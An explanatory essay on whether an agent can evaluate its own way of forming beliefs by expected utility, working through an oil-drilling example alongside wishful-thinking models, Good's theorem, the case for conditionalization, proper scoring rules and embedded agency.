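# Can an agent judge its own way of forming beliefs by expected utility?

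## What does it mean to judge a way of forming beliefs by its utility?

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, usually takes an agent's beliefs as given and identifies the best action based on them. (An agent is anything that holds beliefs and makes choices, such as a person, a company or a program.) The same tools can be used to assess how an agent forms its beliefs, by comparing how much it would gain or lose by forming them one way rather than another. But nobody knows the gain in advance. Estimating it takes probabilities, and the agent gets those from the same way of forming beliefs that is being assessed.

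### Credences, priors and policies

A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a claim, so someone who is 80 percent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents two rules as the core of the Bayesian view. The first is that credences over a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. The second, conditionalization, is for responding to new evidence. The agent sets its credence in every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again, which keeps the ratios between them the same.

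An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it sees any evidence. A belief scheme is a prior together with a rule for revising it. The rule need not be conditionalization. An agent that never revises its prior also has a belief scheme, though probably a bad one.

Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each utility weighted by the outcome's probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the basic advice of expected utility theory is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

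In Harvard's *Unit IV Case Study*, a handout adapted from Raiffa's *Decision Analysis*, an oil prospector must decide whether to drill at a site before his option on it expires. He gives a probability of 0.5 to a dry hole, 0.3 to a wet one and 0.2 to a soaking one. A dry hole would lose him $70,000, a wet one would earn him $50,000 and a soaking one would earn him $200,000. If he cares only about money, the expected utility of drilling is −35,000 + 15,000 + 40,000 = 20,000, compared with 0 for not drilling.

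He can also pay 10,000 for a seismic test. He gives a 0.41 probability to the test showing no structure underground, the worst of the three possible results. If he conditionalizes on that result, his credence in a dry hole rises from 0.5 to about 0.73, and the expected value of drilling is about −30,500. Drilling is still worthwhile after either of the other two results.

"Test, then drill unless the test shows no structure" is a policy, a rule that specifies what the agent does after each possible history. By the prospector's own probabilities, it is worth 22,500 after paying for the test. Suppose instead that he buys the test but never revises his prior. He then drills whatever the result, and his policy is worth only 10,000. The prior, the payoffs and the test are the same in both cases, so the 12,500 difference comes from his bad updating rule. It therefore makes sense to assign an expected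 value to a way of forming beliefs, but this value is calculated from the prospector's own probabilities and is wrong if they are wrong.

### The value of a belief scheme

Write s for a belief scheme, U for utility and P for the evaluating beliefs, meaning the probabilities that someone uses to work out how much utility the scheme will bring. The value of s under P is

V_P(s) = E_P[U | the agent runs s]

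The expected utility of s is the average utility the agent would get if it formed its beliefs by s and acted on them, with each way the world might be weighted by its probability under P. The probabilities in s determine what the agent does, because they determine which act looks best to it at each point, while those in P determine how much that behavior is worth.

Statisticians have long used almost the same quantity, called the Bayes risk. Kempthorne (2016), in *Bayes Procedures*, a set of MIT lecture slides, defines the Bayes risk r(π, δ) of a procedure δ, which takes data and returns an action, with respect to a prior π. One computes the procedure's average loss in each possible state of the world, then averages those losses over the states, weighted by π. With gains in place of losses, this is V_P(s), where π corresponds to P and δ to the policy that s produces. δ need not be the best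 procedure for π, so a statistician can compute the risk of a procedure under one prior even if it is ideal under a different one.

A simplified drilling problem shows how much depends on P. Drilling has a utility of 10 if there is oil and −6 if there is not, and leaving has a utility of 0. No test is available. With credence p in oil, drilling has an expected utility of 10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6, which is positive when p is above 0.375. An agent using scheme A has a credence of 0.3 in oil, so it leaves, while an agent using scheme B has a credence of 0.9, so it drills. An outsider knows that oil is found half the time.

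| Evaluating beliefs | Credence in oil | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.3 | 0 | −1.2 |
| B's | 0.9 | 0 | 8.4 |
| The outsider's | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

If each is scored by its own beliefs, B is worth 8.4 and A is worth 0. If both are scored by A's beliefs, B is worth −1.2 and A ranks higher. The outsider ranks B first, but values it at less than a quarter of its value under B's own beliefs. So the ranking depends on whose beliefs are used, and even evaluators who agree on the ranking can disagree widely about the size of the gap.

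The disagreement has limits, since anyone with a credence above 0.375 ranks B first, whether that credence is 0.4 or 0.99. *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution* turns this kind of observation into a method. It takes the decision rule that is best under a given prior and finds the nearest other prior under which switching to that other prior's best rule would save some fixed amount. For an agent running A, the nearest such credence is 0.4375 for a saving of 1 unit and 0.5, the outsider's credence, for a saving of 2. The agent can learn from this how wrong its prior would have to be for the mistake to lose it a given amount, but not whether its prior is wrong.

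### Where could the evaluating beliefs come from?

Someone who builds a model from the outside can stipulate the probabilities used to judge an agent's beliefs. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization (2021)*, a work of economic theory, does this for an agent who distorts her beliefs in response to her own past choices. The agent has a set of plausible priors she can adopt, one of which is the "material" prior. She may reason with a distorted prior, but the model computes her material utility with the material one. This cleanly separates the scheme being judged, s, from the probabilities used to judge it, P. The separation works because the theorist stipulates which prior is material, and an agent judging its own scheme has no such stipulation to rely on.

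The agent could perhaps judge without any P by using dominance, but this standard can leave the choice open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls an option strongly dominated if some other option has greater utility in every possible state of the world, and the norm forbids choosing such an option. Drilling is better than leaving if there is oil and worse if there is not, so neither dominates the other and the norm permits both. In a forum post on whether rationality comes down to "winning", Jesse Clifton and a co-author make the general point that arguments from dominance show that an agent should behave as if it had some prior and some utility function, but not which prior.

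The Bayesian core doesn't supply one either. The encyclopedia's example is a researcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Some coherent priors make her more confident that the next raven will be black, while others leave her credence unchanged or lower it, and she satisfies conditionalization in every case. Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add a further requirement, typically the principle of indifference, under which the agent spreads its credence evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to. In the drilling case, that seems to mean a credence of 0.5 in oil. But if the possibilities are dry, wet and soaking, an even spread puts 2/3 on oil, and B is worth about 4.7 instead of 2. B is better either way here, but it is easy to choose payoffs for which the better option depends on how the possibilities are divided.

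Clifton and the co-author think that a record of past success, which makes the outsider's figure look more reliable, supports less than it seems to. Past success matters to the agent only as a sign of future success, and only if similar causes are at work in the new case. Even a forecaster who only counts past cases has to choose which ones to count. Raiffa's prospector faces this problem because his files cover "similar and not-so-similar drillings" in the same basin. The belief that the old wells resemble the new site needs its own support, and if that support is the past success of the agent's way of forming beliefs, the same question arises about that success. Clifton and the co-author conclude that the regress has to end in principles that an agent accepts for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

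One reader of the post objected that all such principles are ultimately pragmatic, since people would drop any of them on finding that it led to wrong conclusions. People may well behave that way, but finding that a principle leads to wrong conclusions also requires beliefs about which conclusions were wrong and whether the failures will continue, so the objection does not get rid of P. Records are still useful despite the regress argument. If half of a thousand wells in the same rock struck oil, only a peculiar prior would leave the probability of oil in the next one below 0.375, though calling that prior peculiar is already a judgment about priors.

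An alternative view is that beliefs should be scored by how well they match the truth, not by their practical utility. Philosophers call this score epistemic utility. Using it changes U, but the agent still needs P to calculate expected utility. Suppose that believing a truth has epistemic utility R, believing a falsehood has −W, and suspending judgment has 0. If the agent has credence p in a claim, believing it has expected epistemic utility pR − (1 − p)W, so believing beats suspending judgment when p exceeds W/(R + W). With R = 1 and W = 2, the threshold is 2/3. The agent should then believe that there is oil if it uses B's credence, but suspend judgment if it uses A's or the outsider's.

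### Three sources of circularity

In the plain drilling case, the reasoning is circular only because the scheme being judged supplies the beliefs used to judge it. An agent using A that considers switching to B calculates with 0.3, gets −1.2, and keeps A, while an agent using B calculates with 0.9 and keeps B. Neither makes an arithmetic mistake, and whether there is oil doesn't depend on what either agent believes.

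A second source appears when holding a belief changes the facts the belief is about. Suppose a bank lends only to prospectors who sound sure of themselves, and the loan pays for a rig that reaches deeper oil. An agent that runs B is now more likely to strike oil than one that runs A. We can no longer score both schemes with the same probability of success, because that probability depends on which scheme the agent runs. In the formula, the condition "the agent runs s" used to only pick out an action, but now it also affects the probability of success.

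The seismic test brings in the third source, the agent's need to predict its own later reasoning. Before its price is subtracted, the test is worth 12,500 to a prospector who will conditionalize on the result and nothing to one who will drill regardless. So before he pays, the prospector has to predict how he will reason from the result, using the same reasoning he is trying to predict. The difficulty is greater for a choice the agent is making now. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of open problems about rational agents, points out that if an agent is certain it will not take some action, the action has probability zero, and computing what would follow from it by conditioning means dividing zero by zero. The same problem arises for V_P(s) if P assigns zero probability to the agent's running s.

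### Embedded agents

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant contrast such an agent with a man playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. They call agents like him "dualistic", and their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which maximizes expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. An embedded agent, by contrast, has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

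The game player faces only the first of the three sources of circularity. He needs some prior over games, and he would use that same prior to judge whether it is a good one. He avoids the other two sources because his opinions affect the game only through the buttons he presses, and because he can treat himself as unchanging and indivisible, with later choices that will be the best ones available.

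An embedded agent faces all three problems. Because it is smaller than its environment, it cannot store a fully accurate model of the world, so the truth may not be among the hypotheses its evaluating beliefs cover. That makes the first problem worse than it is for the game player, since more evidence cannot lead the agent to a hypothesis it does not have. Its beliefs are also physical states of the world, which other parts of the world can detect and react to, as the bank does. And because the agent can modify itself, it must also predict its own future reasoning.

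Demski and Garrabrant stress that these features overlap. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it. Suppose two prospectors with identical belief schemes own neighboring plots above a single oil reservoir, which is too small to repay two wells. If one concludes that he should drill, so does the other, and both lose money. To work out whether drilling pays, each has to predict what his own current reasoning will conclude, and that conclusion affects how much oil he can get.

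## What goes wrong if each scheme is scored by its own beliefs?

Suppose an agent calculates the expected utility of each belief scheme using that scheme's own probabilities, then adopts the scheme with the highest score. In the drilling problem, where drilling pays 10 with oil and −6 without, certainty of oil scores highest, at 10. Under this rule, an agent that starts with scheme A's credence of 0.3 in oil should make itself certain of oil and drill, even though drilling has an expected utility of −1.2 by its original beliefs.

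The result holds whatever the rock is like, because moving probability toward an act's largest payoff always raises its expected utility, which is highest when all the probability is there. An agent free to choose its beliefs and its act together therefore picks the act with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. If the prospector had a second site that would pay 11 with oil and lose 1,000 without it, he should become certain of oil there. Yildiz's *Wishful Thinking in Strategic Environments* uses almost the same idea to define a wishful thinker in a game as a player who hopes for the highest payoff consistent with what she knows about the other players' strategies.

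Forbidding certainty hardly helps. A credence of 0.99 scores 9.84 and one of 0.999 scores 9.98, so every permitted scheme scores lower than some more optimistic one. The agent also can't count on evidence to correct its beliefs. Someone certain of oil would pay nothing for a seismic test, and if he got one for free, conditionalizing on any result he had thought possible would leave him certain.

The agent may also stop making an effort. In an example from *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations*, an agent can use effort to bring an outcome up to a level b, but effort lowers its utility, and a random shock with an average of zero also affects the outcome. Given the true distribution of the shock, the best effort is b/2. An agent free to believe what it likes becomes certain that the shock will be exactly b, so it makes no effort and expects the highest possible utility, but on average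 it gets less.

### A cost for distorting beliefs

Some economists model people as choosing their beliefs in roughly this way, because they think people do. These models need something to stop the agent from believing whatever it likes. In *Wishful Thinking*, Caplin and Leahy (2019) use a penalty that grows as the chosen beliefs move away from a set of objective probabilities. Their agent gets utility now from looking forward to good outcomes, which gives it a reason to be optimistic.

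Write r(ω) for the objective probability of a state of the world ω, q(ω) for the probability the agent chooses to assign to it, and u(a, ω) for the payoff of act a in that state. The agent chooses q and a together to maximize

Σ q(ω) u(a, ω) − (1/θ) Σ q(ω) ln[q(ω)/r(ω)]

The first sum is expected utility calculated with the chosen beliefs, the same quantity that led to certainty of oil. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if q and r are the same, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart using the evidence the agent expects to see. The number θ measures how easily the agent can fool itself. The penalty for any distortion becomes prohibitive as θ approaches zero and vanishes as θ grows without limit.

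For a given act, the best beliefs are

q(ω) = r(ω) exp[θu(a, ω)] / Σ r(ω′) exp[θu(a, ω′)]

where exp[x] is the number e raised to the power x and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. With only two states, the agent takes the objective odds of the better one and multiplies them by exp[θ × the difference in payoffs].

Suppose the objective probability of oil is 0.3 and θ is 0.1. The payoffs from drilling with and without oil differ by 16, so an agent that drills multiplies the odds of oil by exp[1.6], or about 4.95. This raises the odds from 3:7 to about 2.12:1, a credence of 0.68. Drilling then has an expected utility of 4.88 by the chosen beliefs, or 1.82 after subtracting the 3.06 penalty for distorting them. Leaving yields 0 whether or not there is oil, so it gives the agent no reason to distort its beliefs. The agent therefore drills, even though drilling is worth −1.2 by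 the objective probabilities. The penalty keeps the agent from becoming certain of oil, but it would prevent the mistake only if θ were below about 0.04.

An impossible state stays impossible because the agent multiplies its probability of zero by a finite number. The penalty for giving it a positive probability would be infinite. As Caplin and Leahy put it, wishful thinking "is not magical thinking". A probability also can't exceed 1, so there is little room for optimism about a state that is already nearly certain. With the same payoffs and θ, an objective probability of 0.05 becomes 0.21 and one of 0.95 becomes 0.99. Both change less than an objective probability of 0.3 does.

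The distortion grows with the stakes because the difference in payoffs is in the exponent. If all the drilling payoffs double, the agent's credence in oil rises from 0.68 to 0.91. The evidence and the penalty for any given distortion stay the same, but the agent gains twice as much from believing in the good outcome. This is a perverse rule for forming beliefs, since it makes the agent least accurate where a mistake would hurt it most.

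Caplin and Leahy use the model to explain procrastination. A person can do a task now at a cost of 1, or wait. The task will cost 0.5 later if she is free and 2 if she is busy. With even odds, waiting has an expected cost of 1.25, so she should act now. With θ = 1, she convinces herself that she has an 82 percent chance of being free, which lowers the expected cost of waiting to 0.77, and she waits. Adding the cost of distorting her beliefs brings the total cost of waiting to about 0.99, barely less than the cost of acting now.

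The same cost can produce pessimism. Caplin and Leahy take it from work by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent on agents who fear that their model of the world is wrong. Such an agent looks for the act that does best under the most damaging beliefs, giving less weight to beliefs far from the reference probabilities. This reverses the sign of θ. With an objective probability of 0.5 and θ = 0.1, the agent evaluates drilling with a credence of 0.17 in oil, so it leaves, giving up an act worth 2. The cost limits how far the beliefs move, while their direction depends on whether the agent looks for the beliefs that make its act look best or worst.

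### Pleasant beliefs with real consequences

Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), put no direct cost on distortion. Their agents pay for optimism by making worse decisions. In the version with two periods, the agent looks forward to an outcome in the first and gets it in the second. The best beliefs maximize

W = ½ E_q[u(a, ω)] + ½ E_r[u(a, ω)]

where a is the act that looks best by the chosen beliefs q. The first term is the pleasure of anticipation, and the second is what the agent will get on average, computed with the objective probabilities. Brunnermeier and Parker use objective probabilities there because they want beliefs that make the agent happy on average over many repetitions, not only in the states it considers likely.

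In the drilling problem, this still leads to certainty of oil. With an objective probability of 0.3, an agent that is certain and drills gets ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1.2) = 4.4, compared with 0 for leaving. Once it has decided to drill, more optimism does no further harm, so it might as well be certain. The model allows this because an agent may treat a possible event as impossible, though it may not treat an impossible event as possible. The objective term changes the decision only if a dry hole costs more than about 18.6, instead of 6. The agent then does better by staying realistic and leaving. Doubling every payoff would not change the decision, because it doubles both terms.

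Certainty is less attractive when the agent chooses how much to invest, because more optimism then leads to a larger and riskier investment. But Brunnermeier and Parker conclude that some optimism is still better than accuracy. Slight optimism noticeably increases the agent's pleasure in anticipation, while the slightly larger investment it leads to is almost as good as the one that is best by the objective probabilities.

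Their standard also does not always pick out one set of beliefs. In one of their examples, identical people can bet on an asset whose good outcome has an objective probability of 0.75. In equilibrium, 78 percent of them believe the probability is 0.82 and bet on the asset, while the other 22 percent believe it is 0.38 and bet against the asset. Both groups have the same well-being, and nobody holds the accurate belief.

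All these distortions come from the pleasure of anticipation. Brunnermeier and Parker show that, in the basic model, any change in behavior caused by distorted beliefs lowers well-being. If the agent cared only about the final outcome, accurate beliefs would do at least as well as any others.

Coutts (2019), in *Testing models of belief bias*, distinguishes these material losses from the direct psychological burden of distorting reality, which is closer to what Caplin and Leahy assume. If losses from bad decisions were the main restraint on bias, paying people more for accuracy should make them less biased. In an experiment reported in *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed people the price history of a financial asset and paid them for predicting a later price accurately. They also got an award that rose with the later price for some and fell with it for others. Those who gained from high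 prices predicted significantly higher prices than the others did. The bias was smaller when the chart left less uncertainty about the price, but it didn't depend on how much he paid for accuracy. This is evidence against Brunnermeier and Parker's account, at least for payments of the size he used.

### Optimism that confirms a choice

In an earlier theoretical paper, Mayraz (2008), in *Priors and Desires*, gets nearly the same formula as Caplin and Leahy without assuming that anyone chooses beliefs. He assumes that payoffs shift beliefs in a regular way. For example, only the payoffs matter and not the labels on the states, and adding the same amount to every payoff makes no difference. If events A and B have payoffs a and b, it follows that

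ln[q(B)/q(A)] = ln[r(B)/r(A)] + ψ(b − a)

where r is now what the person would believe if payoffs had no influence. Optimists have a positive ψ and pessimists a negative one. The payoff works like a piece of evidence, and which "evidence" a person has depends on the act she has settled on.

In Mayraz's example, a picnic is worth 1 if the sun shines and 0 if it rains, while staying home is worth 0.5 either way. Suppose the undistorted probability of sun is 1/3. If an optimist with exp[ψ] = 4 settles on the picnic, her credence in sun rises to 2/3, so the picnic looks better. If she settles on staying home, the weather no longer affects her payoff, so her credence stays at 1/3 and home looks better. Either choice therefore looks better by the beliefs it produces. A pessimist can have the opposite problem, where whichever option she plans looks worse than the other. Suppose the undistorted probability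 is 2/3 and exp[ψ] = 1/4. Planning a picnic lowers her credence to 1/3, which makes home look better, but planning to stay home returns it to 2/3, which makes the picnic look better. The optimist's confidence doesn't affect the weather, unlike optimism that helps bring about what it predicts.

Mayraz also shows that a harsher punishment can encourage crime, because it gives the criminal a stronger motive to believe he won't be caught. The same effect can occur in the drilling example. With ψ = 0.1 and an undistorted probability of 0.3, an agent that has settled on drilling gives it an expected utility of 4.88. If the loss from a dry hole rises from 6 to 10, the agent's credence in oil rises from 0.68 to 0.76 and the expected utility of drilling rises to 5.2, although no outcome has improved. Caplin and Leahy's agent avoids this particular absurdity because it subtracts a penalty for distorting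 its beliefs, so its value for drilling falls from 1.82 to 0.70.

### Describing people and advising an agent

All of these models avoid the circularity because the modeler includes a second set of probabilities that the agent doesn't choose. Caplin and Leahy use it to set the cost of distortion, and Brunnermeier and Parker use it to compute the results of the agent's decisions. Mayraz's model starts from it, and payoffs then distort it. Kovach (2020), in *Twisting the truth*, identifies a similar starting point from the choices a person makes when she has no endowment, meaning she owns nothing that could influence her beliefs.

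This causes no trouble if the aim is to describe people. An economist can look up how often wells strike oil and measure how far prospectors' beliefs depart from that rate, and the prospectors don't need to know the answer. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that the process is unconscious and that the agent can't work out the true probabilities from its own beliefs. Caplin and Leahy mention a reading of that model in which parents choose beliefs for their children, so the parents know the objective probabilities and the children act on the distorted ones.

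An agent looking for advice has to supply the second set of probabilities itself. If its credence in oil is 0.3 and it trusts that credence enough to use it as r, it can already work out that drilling is a mistake. Raising its credence to 0.68 makes sense only if the pleasure of looking forward to oil is worth more to it than the expected loss, and that depends on what the agent values, not on how likely oil is. Caplin and Leahy also allow r to stand for mainstream expert opinion, which may be wrong. The agent would then have to use its own beliefs to judge how far to trust the experts.

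The reference point r must also stay fixed. Suppose the agent moves from 0.3 to 0.68, then takes 0.68 as its new reference point and chooses again. With θ = 0.1, its credence in oil goes to 0.91, then 0.98, then above 0.99. Each step carries a penalty, but the agent still approaches the certainty that scored highest when distortion had no penalty. Caplin and Leahy find a similar drift in a second version of their model, where the agent distorts the meaning of each new signal and then conditionalizes on it correctly. If the payoffs stay the same, its beliefs can still move further and further from the objective ones. They suggest that people may occasionally return to the objective probabilities and correct themselves. An agent without access to those probabilities needs some other set to hold fixed while it compares schemes, and the obvious candidate is its beliefs at the time of the comparison.

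## Why do an agent's present beliefs usually rank themselves first?

Several theorems show that an agent's own scheme will usually come first or tie for first when the agent holds its present beliefs fixed and scores every scheme by them. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.3 in oil has no reason to talk itself into certainty, which it values at −1.2.

We can show why by adding a free test to the drilling problem. The test is right 80 percent of the time whether or not there is oil. Drilling still pays 10 with oil and −6 without it. An agent with a credence of 0.3 in oil assigns a probability of 0.24 to oil and a positive result, 0.14 to no oil and a positive result, 0.06 to oil and a negative result, and 0.56 to no oil and a negative result. The agent can follow four policies.

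| Policy | Value by a credence of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Drill only after a positive result | 0.24 × 10 − 0.14 × 6 = 1.56 |
| Never drill | 0 |
| Always drill | −1.2 |
| Drill only after a negative result | 0.06 × 10 − 0.56 × 6 = −2.76 |

If the agent conditionalizes, a positive result raises its credence in oil to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, and a negative result lowers it to about 0.10. The agent considers drilling worthwhile when its credence is above 0.375, so it drills only after a positive result. This is the best of the four policies. If the agent ignores the test, it never drills and gets 0. If it reads the test backward, it can expect to lose 2.76.

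### Good's theorem on free evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent of this kind never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, retold in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024). Some philosophers held that probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. On that view, a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything known about the race, and both are correct. Ayer asked why anyone would then rather base a bet on the second.

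Good's proof compares two ways of choosing. Write H_i for the possible states of the world, E_k for the possible results of the observation and u_ij for the utility of act j in state i. Then

f(j, k) = Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij

is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is E_k. For drilling, the two parts are 1.56 for a positive result and −2.76 for a negative one. For leaving, both are 0.

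An agent that doesn't look has to choose one act for all results, so the best it can get is max_j Σ_k f(j, k), which here is 0, the larger of 1.56 − 2.76 and 0. An agent that looks can choose a different act for each result, so it can get Σ_k max_j f(j, k), which is 1.56 + 0. The second figure can never be smaller than the first, because an agent that looks can still choose the same act for every result.

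Conditionalization matters because the agent makes the later choice with its later credences. If it conditionalizes, its expected utility for act j after seeing E_k is f(j, k)/P(E_k). Dividing f(j, k) by the same positive number for every act doesn't change the order of the acts, so the act the agent ranks highest after seeing E_k is the one it already ranks highest for that result, given its present beliefs.

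The two figures are equal if one act is best whatever the result. If the agent's credence in oil is 0.9, a negative result lowers it only to 0.69, so the agent drills anyway and the test has no value. Good also applied the theorem to evidence the agent already has. Consulting one's own records is an observation, so one should do it before acting if it takes no time, effort or money.

Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the conclusion is false without restrictions. One assumption of the proof is that looking changes only the agent's beliefs. If the landowner raises the rent when he sees a test crew arrive, a free test may not be worth having.

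The evidence can also be uncertain. Suppose the printout is so faded that the prospector is only 70 percent sure it shows a positive result. A rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey takes a weighted average of the two credences the prospector would have had after a clear result, giving 0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.47. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to agents that update in this way.

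### Conditionalization against every other rule

Good compares gathering evidence with not gathering it. Peter M. Brown (1976) compared conditionalization with every other rule for updating on the same evidence. The blog post *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out his proof. The agent knows that it will learn which proposition in a partition (a set of propositions of which exactly one is true) is the true one, and that it will then choose whichever act has the highest expected utility by its new credences.

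Take any one piece of evidence E. By the present credences conditional on E, the act that a conditionalizer would choose has at least as high an expected utility as the act that any other rule would lead to. Multiplying both sides by the present probability of E turns this into a comparison of how much the two acts contribute to expected utility now. Adding up these comparisons over every possible E gives

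V_P(conditionalize) ≥ V_P(any other rule)

where P stands for the agent's present credences.

Many rules can have the same expected utility in a single decision. Suppose an agent moves only halfway from its old credence to the one Bayes's rule gives. After a positive result, its credence in oil is about 0.47, which is still above 0.375, so it drills and its scheme is also worth 1.56. If it moves only a fifth of the way, its credence reaches only 0.37, so it never drills and gets 0. The halfway rule would do worse than conditionalizing if a dry hole cost 10 instead of 6, because drilling would then require a credence above 0.5. The halfway agent would not drill after a positive result. A conditionalizer would, and its scheme would be worth 1.

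Brown's theorem therefore shows that, by the agent's present beliefs, no other rule has higher expected utility than conditionalization, and that for some decisions conditionalization does strictly better. An agent that knew exactly which decision it would face could do just as well with a cruder rule.

### Scoring credences for accuracy

Accuracy scores can separate credences that lead to the same act. The quadratic score, one of the most common, gives a credence of x in a claim a penalty of (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. An agent whose present credence is p gives x an expected penalty of

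p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

Only the last term depends on x, and it is zero when x = p. With p = 0.3, keeping 0.3 has an expected penalty of 0.21. Moving to 0.5 would raise it to 0.25, and moving to 0.9 would raise it to 0.57. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when expected scores are computed using any probability assignment, that assignment alone has the best expected score.

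Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance from the truth, 1 − x if there is oil and x if there is none. With p = 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.3 + 0.4x. This is 0.42 if the agent keeps its credence of 0.3, but only 0.3 if it becomes certain that there is no oil. An agent that scored its beliefs this way would want to replace every credence below 0.5 with 0 and every credence above 0.5 with 1.

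Levinstein uses a theorem by Mark Schervish to connect proper scores with practical utility. If an agent doesn't know which decisions it will face, it can evaluate a credence by averaging over the good and bad decisions the credence might lead to. Under some natural assumptions, the resulting measure of loss is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose someone offers the prospector a ticket that pays 1 if there is oil, at a price equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. He buys if the price is below his credence x. If there is oil, a person who knew it would buy at any price and gain ½ on average, while the prospector gains x − x²/2, which is ½(1 − x)² less. If there is no oil, the informed person never buys, while the prospector loses ½x² on average. In both states, his loss from not knowing the truth is half the quadratic penalty. Credences of 0.2 and 0.3 lead to the same choice in the original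 drilling problem, but over this range of prices each gives the higher expected payoff when the expectation is calculated with it.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, replace practical utility with accuracy and prove that conditionalization is the unique updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility. For strictly proper scores, the proof follows Brown's, except that the agent chooses a credence instead of an act. Brown could assume that an agent picks the act with the highest expected utility according to its new credences, but the accuracy version needs the new credences to have the highest expected accuracy when calculated from those same credences. Strict propriety guarantees this.

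In the drilling problem, an agent with a credence of 0.3 expects a quadratic penalty of about 0.143 if it conditionalizes on the test, 0.159 if it follows the halfway rule, and 0.21 if it ignores the test. The halfway rule tied for first when the agent was scored on one drilling decision, but it does worse here because its credences are inaccurate even when they lead to the right act.

Both theorems also assume that the agent should maximize an expectation. Some decision theorists allow agents to give extra weight to bad outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow (2022) redid Greaves and Wallace's argument with a risk-sensitive theory of this kind and got a different updating rule.

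### Learning a fact and learning that one has learned it

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, identifies two assumptions behind Greaves and Wallace's result. The propositions the agent might learn must form a partition, and the agent must be certain that whatever it learns will be true. She argues that a rational agent can easily fail to meet the first. For example, it may think it could learn only P, or could learn the conjunction of P and Q. These propositions don't form a partition, because both are true whenever P and Q are both true.

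For example, suppose an assistant calls from a site where the rock is porous. If he sees oil stains he mentions them, and if he doesn't he just reports porous rock. Given that the rock is porous, the prospector assigns these probabilities:

| | Oil | No oil |
|---|---|---|
| Stains | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| No stains | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The assistant, who would have mentioned any stains, reports only that the rock is porous. If the prospector conditionalizes on the rock being porous, his credence in oil is 0.4 and he drills. If he instead conditionalizes on having heard only that the rock is porous, his credence is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and he leaves. Before the call, the first way of updating has an expected utility of 0.4, because he will drill whatever he hears. The second has an expected utility of 2.4, because he will drill only if there are stains.

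Schoenfield proves that the second way is the general answer. An agent that learns P maximizes expected accuracy by conditionalizing on the proposition that it learned P. This agrees with ordinary conditionalization exactly when the agent is certain that it will learn each proposition if and only if that proposition is true. The rule also works for reports that may be false, since an agent can be sure it heard a report of stains without being sure there are stains.

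This approach requires the agent to be certain of what it has learned. J. Dmitri Gallow has objected that some of the plans Schoenfield compares aren't available to an agent whose evidence leaves open what that evidence is. A prospector who can't tell whether the assistant said "stained" or "strained" can't follow a plan that depends on which word it was. Gallow proposes that the agent compare only the plans it could carry out in such a situation, still ranking them by its present beliefs.

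### Should a method recommend itself?

Philosophers have also tried to use self-recommendation as a test for choosing between ways of learning from experience. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis called an inductive method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He thought it would be unreasonable to adopt a method that fails this test. In a later note, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, he wrote that immodesty seems to be a condition of stable trust, since anyone who trusted a modest method should begin by trusting its advice to replace it.

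Lewis applied the test to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed. They differ in a number λ, which controls how slowly the method responds to observed frequencies. With two possible outcomes, the probability that the next well strikes oil, after m strikes in n wells, is

(m + λ/2)/(n + λ)

After one well strikes oil, λ = 2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the next well will too. A very large λ gives a probability close to 1/2, so drilling results barely change the agent's expectations. With λ = 0, the probability equals the observed frequency, so a single strike makes the agent certain that the next well will strike oil.

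Under certain assumptions, exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest, so immodesty could serve as a test for choosing λ. But Lewis found that the method that passes is sometimes the one with λ = 0, which he thought nobody could reasonably adopt. He concluded that the assumptions should be reexamined, including the measure of accuracy. Changing to a strictly proper measure avoids this result, but it also makes the test useless for choosing λ. Each of Carnap's methods gives a probability for the next well, and under a strictly proper measure each of those probabilities has the best expected score when the expectation is calculated with that same probability.

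Allan Gibbard argued that, from an agent's own point of view, aiming directly at the truth gives no guidance. Someone who believes there is oil thinks his belief is true, and so does someone who believes there is none. Both want to believe the truth, but neither can find anything to correct by comparing his beliefs with what he takes the truth to be.

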